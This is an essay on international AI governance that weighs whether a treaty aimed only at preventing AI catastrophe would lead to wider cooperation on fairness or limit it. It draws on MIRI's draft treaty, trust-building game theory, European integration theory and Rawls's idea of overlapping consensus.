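# Agreement on survival alone: a first step towards wider cooperation or a limit on it

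## What an agreement on survival alone is, and what is in dispute

A survival agreement aims only to prevent catastrophe, such as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over artificial intelligence (AI). Rival states, companies or movements can sign one while still disagreeing about justice, rights and the good life. For advanced AI, such a treaty so far exists only in draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out one detailed version, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risk of extinction from AI. The draft would forbid its signatories, at first the United States and China, from building superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) until they can do so safely. Its fifteen articles cover subjects such as training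 limits, chips, inspections and withdrawal. Judging by MIRI's *Summary* (2026), none of them settles who gets the wealth that AI produces.

The dispute is about what happens after parties sign an agreement on survival alone. Some people expect the signatories to build trust and move on to fairer and more ambitious cooperation. Others expect them to stop there, declare success and leave weaker countries with nothing to bargain with. A third group thinks survival should come first whichever prediction is right.

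### A choice for negotiators

Suppose the United States and China offer a pact against the most dangerous AI development to a country with no leading AI company. The country wants the pact, but it also wants computing power for its universities and a share of the gains from AI. It can sign the narrow pact now, hold out for one that also covers fairness, or sign the narrow one with a promise attached that everybody will discuss the rest later.

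The organisers of the international AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, have faced a milder version of this. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, laid out three possible agendas: the safety of the most advanced AI; safety plus the benefits of the same systems; or both of these plus general topics such as misinformation and the future of work. The narrowest agenda allows focused progress but can look like a preoccupation with dangers. The broadest brings in more people but may draw the talks into disputes over social media. Their compromise has two tracks. The leading AI countries and companies would discuss safety in one, and a wider group of countries would discuss the public interest in the other. This is close to "sign now, discuss the rest later". The drawback, as one would expect, is that members of the safety track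 would make up the committee that steers the whole series.

### Scope, depth and membership

"More cooperation" can mean several things, and not saying which causes much confusion. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) distinguishes an institution's scope (the issues it covers) from its membership (who belongs to it).

Depth is how much an agreement demands of its members. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, measure it by how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what states would have done, so Downs and his co-authors suggest estimating it from the situation at signing or from the trend beforehand. The measure is crude, but it helps avoid mistaking a strict-sounding treaty for a deep one. For example, a ban on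 training runs a thousand times larger than anyone plans would sound strict but have a depth of about zero. MIRI's draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs). By 2025, developers had already trained about 30 models with more than ten times that amount, so this limit is very deep.

Deepening an agreement means making its existing demands stricter, while widening it means adding aims. Suppose two states agree in the first year to tell each other about every very large training run. In the third year they admit each other's inspectors, and in the fifth they stop such runs altogether. They have deepened the agreement without widening it, because every clause still serves to prevent catastrophe. If in the sixth year they add a clause that gives poorer members time on their computers, they have widened it, even though the rules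 on training stay the same.

MIRI's suggested route to a treaty is much like the first five years of that story. Washington and Beijing would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then warn each other of major training runs, and then negotiate limits that each can verify. Other countries would join afterwards. The agreement would get deeper and gain members without adding a new aim. Trade cooperation, by contrast, expanded into new sectors. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, as Koremenos and her co-authors note, left out several major sectors, and its successor, the World Trade Organization, took in agriculture and services.

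(Usage varies. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) contrasts "breadth" with depth, but breadth there means the number of participants. Here "wide" always refers to aims.)

These dimensions do not add up to a single score. Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006), count a programme as more ambitious if it has more parties, more issues, stricter rules or more supranational authority, other things being equal. They concede that when one programme covers more issues and another has stricter rules, it may be far from clear which is more ambitious. So a survival pact that gets steadily stricter for thirty years is a success of a kind, but it is not evidence that survival pacts lead to fairness.

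The lowest common denominator is the set of terms acceptable to the least willing of the parties whose consent is needed. A reluctant state whose consent is not needed may refuse to join, but it cannot limit the others to the terms it would accept.

There is disagreement about what belongs in the minimum, and only some of the proposed items concern survival. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes article that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) reprinted, finds that governments are converging on four dangers: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators cannot control. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) also calls for a "minimum common denominator", but one made up of bans on such things as biometric mass surveillance, social scoring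 and predictive policing. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 public appeal, lists dangers ranging from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment, then calls for agreement on "universally unacceptable risks".

Global Partners Digital and the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* both ask for red lines, which are prohibitions on the worst uses or outcomes. The GCSP article favours milder tools, such as testing before release and incident reporting. A baseline is a positive condition that must always hold, such as decent working conditions for people who label data for AI companies. In *AI Governance from the South*, Shobhit S. and Sadhana Sanjay (2026) want baselines on labour, ecology, public accountability and the distribution of value, and would also treat breaching a baseline as crossing a red line. A survival agreement in the strict sense has red lines but no such baselines. Actual proposals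 can blur this distinction. For example, the Manchester Compact, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), combines human control of AI with a wish that AI serve science and medicine.

### Three questions that get run together

People who argue about survival agreements are often answering different questions.

The causal question is whether a survival agreement makes wider cooperation more likely. The comparative question is whether to compare it with no agreement or with a broader one that the parties could really have reached. The evaluative question is how bad it would be if cooperation went no further than survival.

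A bit of arithmetic shows how they fit together. Give the outcome with no agreement a value of 0 and the outcome with a broad agreement, covering survival and fairness, a value of 1. Let *s* be the value of survival alone, somewhere in between. Let *w* be the chance that the parties later widen a narrow pact, and *b* the chance that holding out ends in a broad pact, with no agreement at all if it fails. Then:

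- signing the narrow pact is worth *s* + *w*(1 − *s*) on average;
- holding out is worth *b*.

Now suppose *w* is 10% and *b* is 50%. The narrow pact then cuts the chance of wider cooperation from 50% to 10%, so those who call it a ceiling are right about its effect. But if survival alone is worth 0.9, signing scores 0.91 against 0.5 for holding out, and refusing would be reckless. If survival alone is worth only 0.2, perhaps because the surviving world would be very unjust, signing scores 0.28 and holding out is better. If the broad pact was also unlikely from the start, with *b* at 5%, signing is better even when survival alone is worth 0.2.

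So a person can, without contradiction, believe that survival pacts discourage wider cooperation and still want to sign one. But anyone who thinks the narrow pact makes wider cooperation more likely, with *w* above *b*, has no reason in this calculation to hold out.

The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves things out. Delay may itself cause deaths. A delegation that holds out and fails may still get to sign the narrow pact a year later, which makes holding out less risky. Failing to reach a new agreement also does not always mean having no rules, because, as Hovi and Sprinz point out, an older arrangement often continues when talks fail. A promise to discuss fairness later would be worth having if it raised *w*, but we would have to look at past cases to know whether such promises do.

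The evaluative question also depends on how long the stop lasts. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), most proposals to limit AI development expect the limits to end, because broad restrictions mean giving up the technology's benefits. A stop of at least twenty years is a different loss from a permanent one, though the difference may feel small to someone who is sixty.

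### How a minimum could become a limit

"The floor becomes the ceiling" is a slogan that covers at least four separate processes. Any of them could occur without the others.

After a survival pact that everyone keeps, negotiators may lower their aims, and might well prefer another easy agreement to a difficult one about sharing wealth. Downs and his co-authors tell a story about a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts, finds few of them in a district that has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. The orchestras may just have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose their treaties, so a high rate of compliance is little evidence of how much any of them has given up. Evidence that negotiators had lowered their aims would be goals that delegations used to include in drafts and negotiating mandates and no longer do.

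The public may lose interest once an agreement is made. *International Environmental Law*, a Vermont Law Review article from about 2004, compares the first generation of global environmental treaties to weak medicine for a serious disease. In the analogy, the medicine helped a little but also led people to think that an effective treatment was under way. The analogy does not by itself establish that treaties affect opinion in this way, but researchers can test the claim by asking people before and after they hear of an agreement.

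Weaker parties may lose leverage, the power to obtain terms by withholding something that another party needs. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons. This is issue linkage, agreement on one matter in return for agreement on another, and it was possible because those states could still refuse to sign. A country that signs an AI pact unconditionally can no longer withhold its signature to obtain other terms. It can threaten to leave, but the threat is credible only as far as the country is willing to live with the danger that made it sign. Its delegation may want fairness as much as before but have less to trade for it.

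Finally, an agreement's rules can make later change hard. Koremenos and her co-authors argue that Japan and Germany play a modest part in the United Nations because they have been unable to reverse the decision of 1944–45 to leave them off the Security Council. MIRI's draft has a review conference every three years, but any fundamental amendment needs consensus on an Executive Council that would consist initially, and perhaps permanently, of the United States and China. A country that joined later and wanted a clause on sharing benefits would need both to agree. Negotiators can also write rules that make later change easier. Some commodity agreements expire after five to seven years, so the parties have to renegotiate, and regular rounds of trade talks gave governments a place to plan the World Trade Organization.

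### The three positions

The *stepping-stone view* is that a survival agreement tends to lead to cooperation on wider aims. Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, holds a nearly pure form of it. She proposes starting at "level zero", a global pact against catastrophe with no mention of human rights or other contested values, and adding optional protocols on other goals once the organisation exists. The view would be supported by cases where parties to a narrow pact later added new aims, did so through the institutions or habits the pact had created, and did so more often than similar parties without one. The last condition is the hardest to meet. The GCSP article cites civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance as regimes that grew from narrow beginnings, but it selects regimes that grew and leaves out any that did not. The article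 also proposes that the rules for frontier AI stay confined to its four dangers, so the growth it describes may be mostly deepening, meaning stricter rules for the same aims. Decades of such deepening with no new aims would count against the view.

The *ceiling view* is that a survival agreement tends to stop cooperation at the minimum. S. and Sanjay come near it when they write that the growing emphasis on AI safety confines governance to technical and often speculative risks and neglects existing inequality, though they are criticizing a way of thinking about AI and not a treaty. Strong evidence for this view would be a wider proposal that had real support before a narrow pact and none afterwards, especially if governments cited the pact as their reason for dropping it. If the proposal was already failing, the pact did not stop it. Agreements that joined security to wider aims, such as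 human rights in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, are also relevant to whether a broader deal was ever attainable.

The *survival-first view* is that preventing catastrophe should take priority, whatever the effect on wider cooperation. MIRI argues for something like this, on the grounds that the treaty would allow time for safety research and stronger coordination. *A Narrow Path*, a plan that *Local Detours on A Narrow Path* examines, likewise starts with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models and leaves later goals to later phases. The view is a judgment about priorities, so the record of past treaties cannot settle it outright, but evidence can bear on its premises. The case for it is stronger if catastrophe is likely and near, and if a narrow pact would reduce the danger. The case is weaker if a broad pact could be reached in time, or if countries whose cooperation the narrow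 pact needs refuse to join without fairer terms, because negotiators would then have to address fairness in order to secure survival.

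## The case that working together on survival builds trust and institutions for more

People who hold the stepping-stone view expect a survival agreement to lead to wider cooperation for three main reasons. Rivals who keep a pact may come to trust each other. The pact also creates offices, staff and habits that make the next agreement easier to reach. Finally, while working on one task, the parties may find problems that they can solve only by cooperating on another. Political scientists call this last process spillover.

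### Trust

Around 1960 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for enemies to build trust before signing any agreement. In a talk that the Harvard Crimson reported in *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he said that in the arms race each warlike step by one side brought a matching step from the other, along with a matching picture of the enemy. If governments copy each other's threats, they might also copy each other's concessions.

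Bunn (2023), in *Biden Must Heed JFK’s Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, describes Osgood's scheme, Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction (GRIT). One government announces a new, peaceful policy and takes a step on its own, large enough for its rival to notice but too small to endanger its own security. It invites a response but makes no specific demand, since a suspicious rival would probably think the demand excessive. If the rival responds, the first government takes a bigger step; if not, it keeps taking small ones. If the rival does something warlike, the first government responds in proportion and leaves the way open for further progress.

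Bunn's main example begins in June 1963, when President Kennedy announced a halt to American nuclear tests. The Soviet Union paused its own tests, the two governments agreed on a hotline in less than ten days, and they completed the Limited Test Ban Treaty within about a month and a half. Both then announced cuts in the production of nuclear material for weapons and pulled some troops back from the front in Central Europe.

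Kennedy was probably not following Osgood. Bunn wrote in *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. But according to the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said that he had not heard of GRIT until much later and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. By autumn the thaw was stalling. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, whom the magazine quotes, blamed West German objections, the approaching election and the Soviet habit of answering with new initiatives, which Washington then had to match.

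Earlier attempts had gone worse. President Eisenhower's 1955 Open Skies plan would have let each side fly over the other's territory, but CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) counts it as a failure. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61 worked for a while and then broke down.

A more basic difficulty is that a hostile government can also make small concessions to lull its rival. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, worked out that a concession is informative only if a trustworthy state would risk making it and an untrustworthy state would not.

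*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) provides the payoffs for a numerical example of how this works. Suppose two states are considering a joint halt to very large AI training runs. An honest state gets 2 if both comply, 1 if only it cheats, 0 if both cheat, and −1 if only the other cheats. A hostile state gets 1 if both comply and 2 if only it cheats, and its other two payoffs are the same. Each state knows its own type and thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is honest.

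Even if honest states could be relied on to comply, an honest state would expect 2 × ⅓ − 1 × ⅔ = 0 from complying and 1 × ⅓ ≈ 0.33 from cheating. It therefore cheats, and two honest states can miss a halt that both want.

The states could first make another agreement, perhaps on inspecting some data centres, with payoffs *k* times those of the halt. They would go ahead with the halt only if both complied with the first agreement, since each would take the other's compliance as proof of honesty. The table shows a state's expected total payoff from both rounds.

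| Stakes of the first step (*k*) | Honest state complies | Honest state cheats | Hostile state complies, then cheats on the halt | Hostile state cheats at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | −0.33 | 2.00 |

When the first step is tiny, the hostile state does better by complying, so compliance isn't evidence of honesty. When the step is very large, even the honest state does better by cheating. The two behave differently, with the honest state complying and the hostile one cheating, only when *k*, the size of the step, is between ⅔ and 2.

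More generally, if *t* is the initial chance that the other state is honest, and *t* is below one half, the first step works when *k* is between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). If *t* is 10%, *k* must be between 0.20 and 0.25. Very suspicious states can therefore still find a first step that reveals their intentions, as Kydd argued, but only a narrow range of sizes will work.

People build trust less successfully than the model's perfectly rational players. Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, play the game for money. Medium-sized first steps worked best, as Kydd's theory implies, but even at the best size, pairs of honest players cooperated in the second round only a little over 40% of the time. With high initial trust, the best figure was 54%. With low initial trust, honest pairs failed 60–80% of the time even with medium-sized first steps. Diplomats may do better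 than students, though they never know the payoffs and odds exactly, as the students did.

Even if trust does grow, it may not carry over to other subjects. Sarah Bidgood thinks GRIT could help the United States and Russia today, but she notes an objection from another scholar, Wheeler, that nothing in the scheme ensures a state will prove trustworthy on other issues where the stakes are higher.

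This objection seems especially serious for a survival agreement. Even a government that cares nothing for fairness has a selfish reason to keep a pact against human extinction, so rivals who see it comply learn little about whether it would share the wealth from AI.

Some wider agreements fail even though everyone would like the result, because nobody trusts the others to keep them. A government that has accepted intrusive inspections for ten years has shown that it can keep a promise even when it would have gained by cheating. That record makes its next promise easier to believe, whatever the subject, provided the government wants to make one.

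One of Osgood's rules, which the Clinton St. Quarterly quotes, was to spread the initiatives over cultural, scientific, economic, political and legal matters as well as disarmament, so he did not rely on trust carrying over by itself. A pact that deals only with catastrophe cannot follow that rule, though its members could take steps in other fields alongside it. Kennedy's speech was followed mostly by more cooperation on survival. Bunn also credits the thaw with preparing the way for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Of these results, that treaty's offer of peaceful nuclear technology comes closest to a wider aim.

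### Inspectors, secretariats and regular meetings

A survival pact can make later agreements cheaper even if its members never come to trust each other. Suppose that setting up a body of inspectors and a secretariat costs the parties 10, and that a scheme for sharing computing power is worth 6 to them. They would not create the body just for the scheme. But if they have already paid for the body as part of a survival pact, and running the scheme through it costs only 2 more, the scheme is worthwhile.

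Chinese and Western AI scientists who met in Venice called for an international body in a statement reproduced in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. At first, the body would oversee a minimal set of measures, which are registering models, disclosing information about them and setting tripwires for dangerous abilities. It could later set standards and check that countries were enforcing them. The scientists add that trusted methods of verification have let states commit to specific agreements despite wider tensions. Gardels compares their meetings to the Pugwash conferences, which brought scientists from East and West together from 1957 and influenced treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. One standing forum helped with several agreements, as the argument from institutions would lead us to expect, but all of them were about weapons.

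The main weakness of this argument is that institutions mostly help with tasks close to the ones they already perform. A chip inspector is a great help in negotiating a stricter limit on chips but not much help in deciding what a poor country is owed. *Failing forward?* (Jones, Kelemen and Meunier, 2021) observes a similar difficulty in the European Union, whose institutions find it hard to break into new policy areas. When European leaders were arguing during the pandemic about who should issue common debt, the European Commission benefited from already being able to borrow on the markets. In defence, where it had limited powers, it could put little pressure on governments.

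Some of what inspectors learn under a survival pact has other uses. If they know where the world's AI chips are, they also know which countries have hardly any, and a scheme for sharing computing power would need that information. The pact would therefore make fair access to computing power easier to negotiate, but it would help less with other kinds of fairness, such as better working conditions for the people who label data.

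### Spillover

The theory of spillover offers the most hope, because it holds that cooperation would spread even among governments that had no plans to extend it. It grew out of the functionalism of David Mitrany, a political theorist who wanted international bodies built around practical human needs and run largely by experts, each in whatever form suited its task. The political scientist Ernst Haas took up the idea in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), a study of the first years of the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six countries had pooled control of their coal and steel industries.

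Once six countries have a common market in coal, railway charges affect whose coal is cheapest, so producers who lose by those charges have a reason to demand common transport rules. Haas was at least as interested in the political side of the process. Companies, trade unions and parties notice that a new centre is making decisions that affect them, so they start lobbying it and organising across borders. Rosamond (2005) stresses in *The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies* that they do this in pursuit of their own interests. They need not feel attached to Europe, but over time their loyalties and expectations shift, and they may come to want new things from the centre.

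*Transformations in World Politics* (Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues, 2005) reports that none of the leading realists, who explain world politics by the struggle for power, believed European unification could succeed. Yet the Treaty of Rome created the Common Market in 1957. That such doubts were raised about France and Germany is a reason to question claims that the United States and China could never move from cooperating on AI safety to sharing wealth.

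The analogy is weak in two places, however. First, Haas thought integration was more likely among societies with many organised interests, because those groups do much of the pushing for it. Independent trade unions and business associations could press Washington for a wider AI agreement but could hardly press Beijing in the same way. Second, *E.B・ハースの統合論*, a Japanese study of Haas, recounts the scholar Takehiko Kamo's objection that the plan for a European Defence Community collapsed even though the Coal and Steel Community already existed. Kamo saw a gulf between the politics of welfare and the politics of defence, and a survival pact on AI would have to cross it in the opposite direction, from defence to welfare.

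Haas himself came to doubt the theory. In 1975 he wrote that it had disappointed partly because it had not allowed for changes in what governments and other actors wanted. A year later Haas (1976), in *Turbulent fields and the theory of regional integration*, called theories of regional integration "obsolescent" and listed three assumptions that no longer held: that the process would end in a definite set of institutions, that governments would favour their regional partners over outsiders when the two conflicted, and that they would make decisions piecemeal. Haas thought most governments in the European Communities had not behaved this way since 1968. They had noticed how many issues depended on each other and were trying to link them deliberately to avoid piecemeal solutions.

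The last of these changes matters most for survival agreements. If governments take small steps without looking far ahead, a narrow pact can draw them into commitments they would have refused at the start. Governments that look ahead can foresee this spillover, and one that objects to the wider commitments may refuse the pact or insist on a clause that limits it to its original purpose.

Rosamond defends Haas against critics who treat the 1975 essay as the end of the theory. He argues that the theory always allowed for people changing their minds. That seems fair, but it makes the theory less useful to the stepping-stone view. If interests can shift away from cooperation as easily as towards it, spillover may or may not happen, and we need to know when it does.

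### Failing forward

Jones, Kelemen and Meunier offer a partial answer, first set out in *Failing Forward? The Euro Crisis and the Incomplete Nature of European Integration* (2016). They argue that a series of inadequate bargains has deepened European integration. Governments that want different things settle on the lowest common denominator, so they create institutions with gaps, which help to cause a crisis. Rather than lose what they have built, the governments agree to the least reform that will save it. That reform leaves new gaps and, in time, leads to a new crisis.

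The euro is their main case. European countries adopted a common currency without completing the institutions needed to run it, and during the debt crisis leaders repeatedly used stopgaps that many of them knew would not last. In December 2011, for example, the European Central Bank introduced long-term loans to banks that appeared to steady the markets for Spanish and Italian government debt. The loans also tied the banks and governments more closely together, and another crisis followed the next summer. Over the decade, European institutions nevertheless gained power.

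This theory is attractive to anyone who wants to start with a minimal agreement, because the agreement's faults keep the process going. The three scholars say it applies only when the crisis is severe, the common institutions already have some but not all of the power in the field, and retreat would cause large losses. They also give cases where the process stalled or went backwards. The EU did not respond effectively to attacks on the rule of law in Hungary and Poland, and a backlash over the rights of EU citizens contributed to Britain's departure. A public that sees one crisis after another may also turn against the whole project, although support for the EU recovered after the crises of the 2010s.

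Governments can learn from the failure of a pact against AI catastrophe only if people survive it. A gap in the rules for banks can cause a recession, but a gap in the rules for superintelligence might kill everyone. The theory therefore works only if lesser accidents come first and alarm governments enough to make them negotiate again. Governments might also have too little to lose by leaving such a pact. Leaving the euro would have been ruinous for Greece, whereas a country that left an AI pact could hope to gain a lead.

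Crises also tend to lead members to fix whatever failed. If a company hides a dangerous training run, the members will want better inspections, which would strengthen the pact but not extend it to other issues. They would take up fairness if unfairness had caused the crisis. For example, if a country that had received nothing from the pact let companies build forbidden systems on its territory, the members might offer it a share of the benefits to make it stop. This is probably the most plausible way for a failure to widen a survival agreement, but it depends on the excluded country being able to host dangerous development.

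### The argument as made for AI

Thomas Greminger, a Swiss ambassador who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, has made a case for a compact on extreme AI risks that relies little on trust. In *Launch of the report on global compact on extreme AI risks* (2026), he argues that "convergence in threat perceptions can lead to a convergence of responses". Rivals who fear the same thing can take similar precautions, each for its own sake. The report he was launching, by the think tank Strategic Foresight Group, finds that this is already happening. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) summarises it as saying that countries as different as the United States, China, India and Brazil are increasingly handling the most severe risks in complementary ways.

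A month later, in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), Greminger wrote that "the bar for cooperation need not be high", since a shared sense of threat may be enough to get even strategic rivals to negotiate. He argued that countries with very different outlooks can still agree, citing earlier cooperation on nuclear proliferation, infectious disease and the ozone layer, and recent treaties on cybercrime and ocean conservation. He wants common definitions of extreme risks, minimum safeguards and ways of responding together.

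Greminger comes closest to the institutional mechanism above, because he hopes that a light framework will lead to global mechanisms that work together. But those mechanisms would still manage extreme risks. He does not promise that the compact will widen, so favouring a narrow start does not make him a supporter of the stepping-stone view. If fear holds the parties together, it gives them no reason to move on to matters that do not frighten them.

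Other proposals for talks between Washington and Beijing are similarly restrained. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* relies on trust, with the two countries regularly exchanging information and research and perhaps discussing red lines once confidence had grown. But it would keep any talks on international regulation or export controls separate. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) favours a narrow conversation about the most extreme risks and considers a grand bargain to broadly ease the AI rivalry neither realistic nor desirable.

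Bayer does promise wider cooperation. Her treaty body, the Global AI Treaty Organisation, would include governments and the major AI companies. It would monitor the development of very advanced AI, set basic safety requirements and respond to crises. It would also control access to the most capable application programming interfaces (APIs), which companies need to use developers' models in their own software. Bayer would list these APIs in a central register, under contracts that set basic ethical standards, and a company that broke the rules could lose access.

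She relies mainly on institutions, and likens adding optional protocols later to the way the United Nations developed. Trust plays a smaller part, since she says the venture needs a basic level of it from the start. She doesn't explain why governments that had refused to discuss a goal at the start would accept it later. Optional protocols partly avoid this problem because willing members can go ahead without the rest, but then the agreement on wider goals has fewer members than the one on survival.

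Bayer's reason for starting with narrow cooperation also counts against widening it later. She says international bodies that avoid discussing values cooperate more successfully, and gives the example of the IEEE, an engineers' organisation that sets technical standards. If her proposed organisation would work for that reason, its members will have a good argument for keeping values out of it permanently. She even suggests regional agreements to prevent states from using its strongest tool, control of APIs, for other purposes.

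## Whether a truce between rivals can turn into agreement on principle

Bayer leaves open how rivals who keep a truce over their values would come to agree about justice. The American philosopher John Rawls (1987) offered an explanation in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, though he was writing about the citizens of a single country.

### From truce to principle

Rawls calls this kind of truce a modus vivendi. His standard example is a treaty between two states whose interests conflict. Sensible negotiators draft the terms so that both states know neither would gain by breaking them. Each state complies for its own benefit, which includes its reputation for honouring treaties, and each remains ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense if conditions change. An AI pact based on shared fear, like the one Greminger proposes, would begin as a modus vivendi.

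In an overlapping consensus, by contrast, people with different religions and philosophies endorse the same principles for their own moral reasons. One citizen may support freedom of worship because she thinks faith must be free, and another because he shares John Stuart Mill's ideal of individuality.

A truce and an overlapping consensus differ in what happens when one group becomes dominant. In the sixteenth century, both Catholics and Protestants thought that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and repress heresy, so whichever side became dominant would have ended toleration. In an overlapping consensus, the dominant group would go on tolerating everyone else.

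Rawls (2005), in *Political Liberalism*, a book first published in 1993, puts a halfway point between the two, which he calls a constitutional consensus. Cohen (1994), in *Pluralism and Proceduralism*, describes it as agreement on the procedures of democratic government and the rights that those procedures need. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. After long religious wars, Catholics and Protestants reluctantly accept toleration, because the only alternative is more war.
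2. Most people's moral and religious outlooks are loose. Few believers have worked out whether their faith requires toleration, merely permits it or forbids it.
3. They can therefore come to value toleration for what it does. It takes explosive questions off the political agenda, its rules are fairly easy to apply, and it encourages people to meet their opponents halfway.
4. People who see others deliberately doing their part in a fair arrangement tend to trust them, and this trust grows the longer the arrangement succeeds.
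5. Believers who later notice a conflict between their doctrine and toleration may well revise the doctrine. Once enough of them support the constitution on principle, the country has a constitutional consensus.
6. Groups that want to change the law need support from outsiders. Quoting scripture to people who don't accept it wins few votes, so each group has to look for reasons that others can share.
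7. Voting rules leave many disputes open, such as what freedom of conscience covers and what society owes the poor. As judges, politicians and citizens argue about these, they develop common ideas of fairness, and eventually reach an overlapping consensus.

People who hold their doctrines loosely can come to value toleration before they have decided what their doctrine says about it. As cooperation becomes a habit, they come to trust each other. Rawls suggests that it is hard to go on believing in the damnation of people with whom one has long cooperated on fair terms. After that, groups move towards agreement on principle mainly because they need to persuade outsiders.

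(Cohen describes an overlapping consensus as both "broader" and "deeper" than a constitutional one. "Broader" is close to what widening means here, since it refers to further subjects such as fair distribution. "Deeper" refers to agreement on underlying ideas, such as what fairness is, and has nothing to do with how much an agreement demands.)

People may come to keep a bargain for better reasons, or its terms may expand, and the first can happen without the second. Washington and Beijing might become convinced that risking everybody's lives is wrong, and so keep a survival pact even when cheating looked advantageous, while sharing none of the wealth from AI. A survival pact would start with much less than the original truce in the 1987 version of the argument, whose terms hardly need to expand because they already include basic rights and enough material means for everybody to use them.

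Rawls also claims less than the stepping-stone view, which requires that truces tend to turn into agreement on principle. In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (2001) says that to answer critics who called an overlapping consensus utopian, he need only show that this change is a real possibility.

The philosopher Stuart Hampshire doubted that agreement could extend to fair distribution. According to Cohen, he thought people with different moralities agree only that certain things, such as murder, starvation and torture, are great evils, and that fair procedures are needed to avoid them. If so, a divided world may be able to agree on little more than a list of catastrophes to prevent.

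Cohen replies that procedure and substance can't be separated. Democracy works only with certain rights and with conditions that make people willing to accept results they dislike. So if people can agree on democracy despite their moral differences, they can also agree on a good deal about justice. Cohen stresses that this claim is conditional, and the argument is about democracies, but something similar might hold for a treaty. A country may be more willing to obey an AI treaty body's order to close its data centres if it thinks the body treats it fairly.

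### What survives between states

Rawls put off the question of relations between states until he had a satisfactory theory for a single society. He did not expect a world government to provide the shared courts and citizenship that states lack, because he agreed with Kant that a world state would be either despotic or troubled by civil war.

The most obvious difference between a treaty and a truce within a society is that a state can withdraw from a treaty. Rawls assumes that people enter a political society by birth and leave it by death, so those who dislike its terms have to go on living with them. Courts and police can also protect toleration from a group that would like to end it, which gives the group decades to get used to it. A treaty between great powers has no such protection, so it has to depend on self-interest while habits of cooperation are still forming.

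Rival states are also under less pressure than political parties to persuade outsiders. A party needs a majority, but a fundamental amendment to MIRI's draft would at first need only the United States and China to agree, and either could offer the other a trade concession instead of a reason that a third country would accept. The pressure would be greater in a body where many countries vote.

Between rival states, only a few people can build trust through long acquaintance. A Catholic shopkeeper in a tolerant town served Protestant customers every day, but hardly anyone in Washington regularly deals with anyone in Beijing. Under a pact, inspectors, diplomats and scientists would deal regularly with their counterparts, as scientists did at the Pugwash conferences, but they would still have to convince their governments to trust the other side.

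The looseness of people's doctrines is probably the part of Rawls's account that applies best to governing parties. Few of them, communist or democratic, have worked out whether their doctrine requires, permits or forbids sharing computing power with foreigners. If they began sharing it, they might come to value the practice before anybody noticed a conflict with their doctrine. But on Rawls's account, people grow attached to the arrangement they live under. Under a pact that only restricts dangerous AI, they could grow attached to those restrictions, but they would get no experience of sharing.

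The truce would also have to turn into agreement on principle quickly. Rawls expected this change to take generations, while the moratorium in *A Narrow Path* would last 20 years.

### Truce as an end in itself

The British philosopher John Gray sees no need for a truce to turn into agreement on principle. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), he argues that the liberal state began as a search for a modus vivendi, and that toleration should serve that purpose again in a world with more varied ways of life. His reason is value pluralism, which a review from the Hoover Institution explains as the idea that there are many human goods, some of which cannot be compared in value. If a monk's life and a merchant's are good in ways that no common scale can measure, then neither is mistaken in refusing to live like the other, and peace between them is a worthy aim in its own right.

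Someone who agrees with Gray could welcome a survival pact and not mind if it never grew into agreement about the good life. Someone who holds the survival-first view, by contrast, can think fuller agreement is very valuable but less urgent than preventing catastrophe.

Hausheer, however, points out in *Imperial tendency lurking in liberalism*, a review of Gray's book, that a member of a warrior class might rather dominate others, or die fighting, than coexist with them. People who do want peace may still disagree about what it involves, since one group's peaceful coexistence can be another's interference. They could easily disagree in this way about inspections of data centres. Gray's criticism of Rawls, that he builds a contested way of life into terms meant for everyone, may therefore apply to Gray too. Mehta (1997), in *Pluralism After Liberalism*, had already argued that under modern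 conditions any half-decent modus vivendi would look more liberal than Gray supposed. If Mehta is right, a tolerable truce contains some of the fairness that Gray treats as optional.

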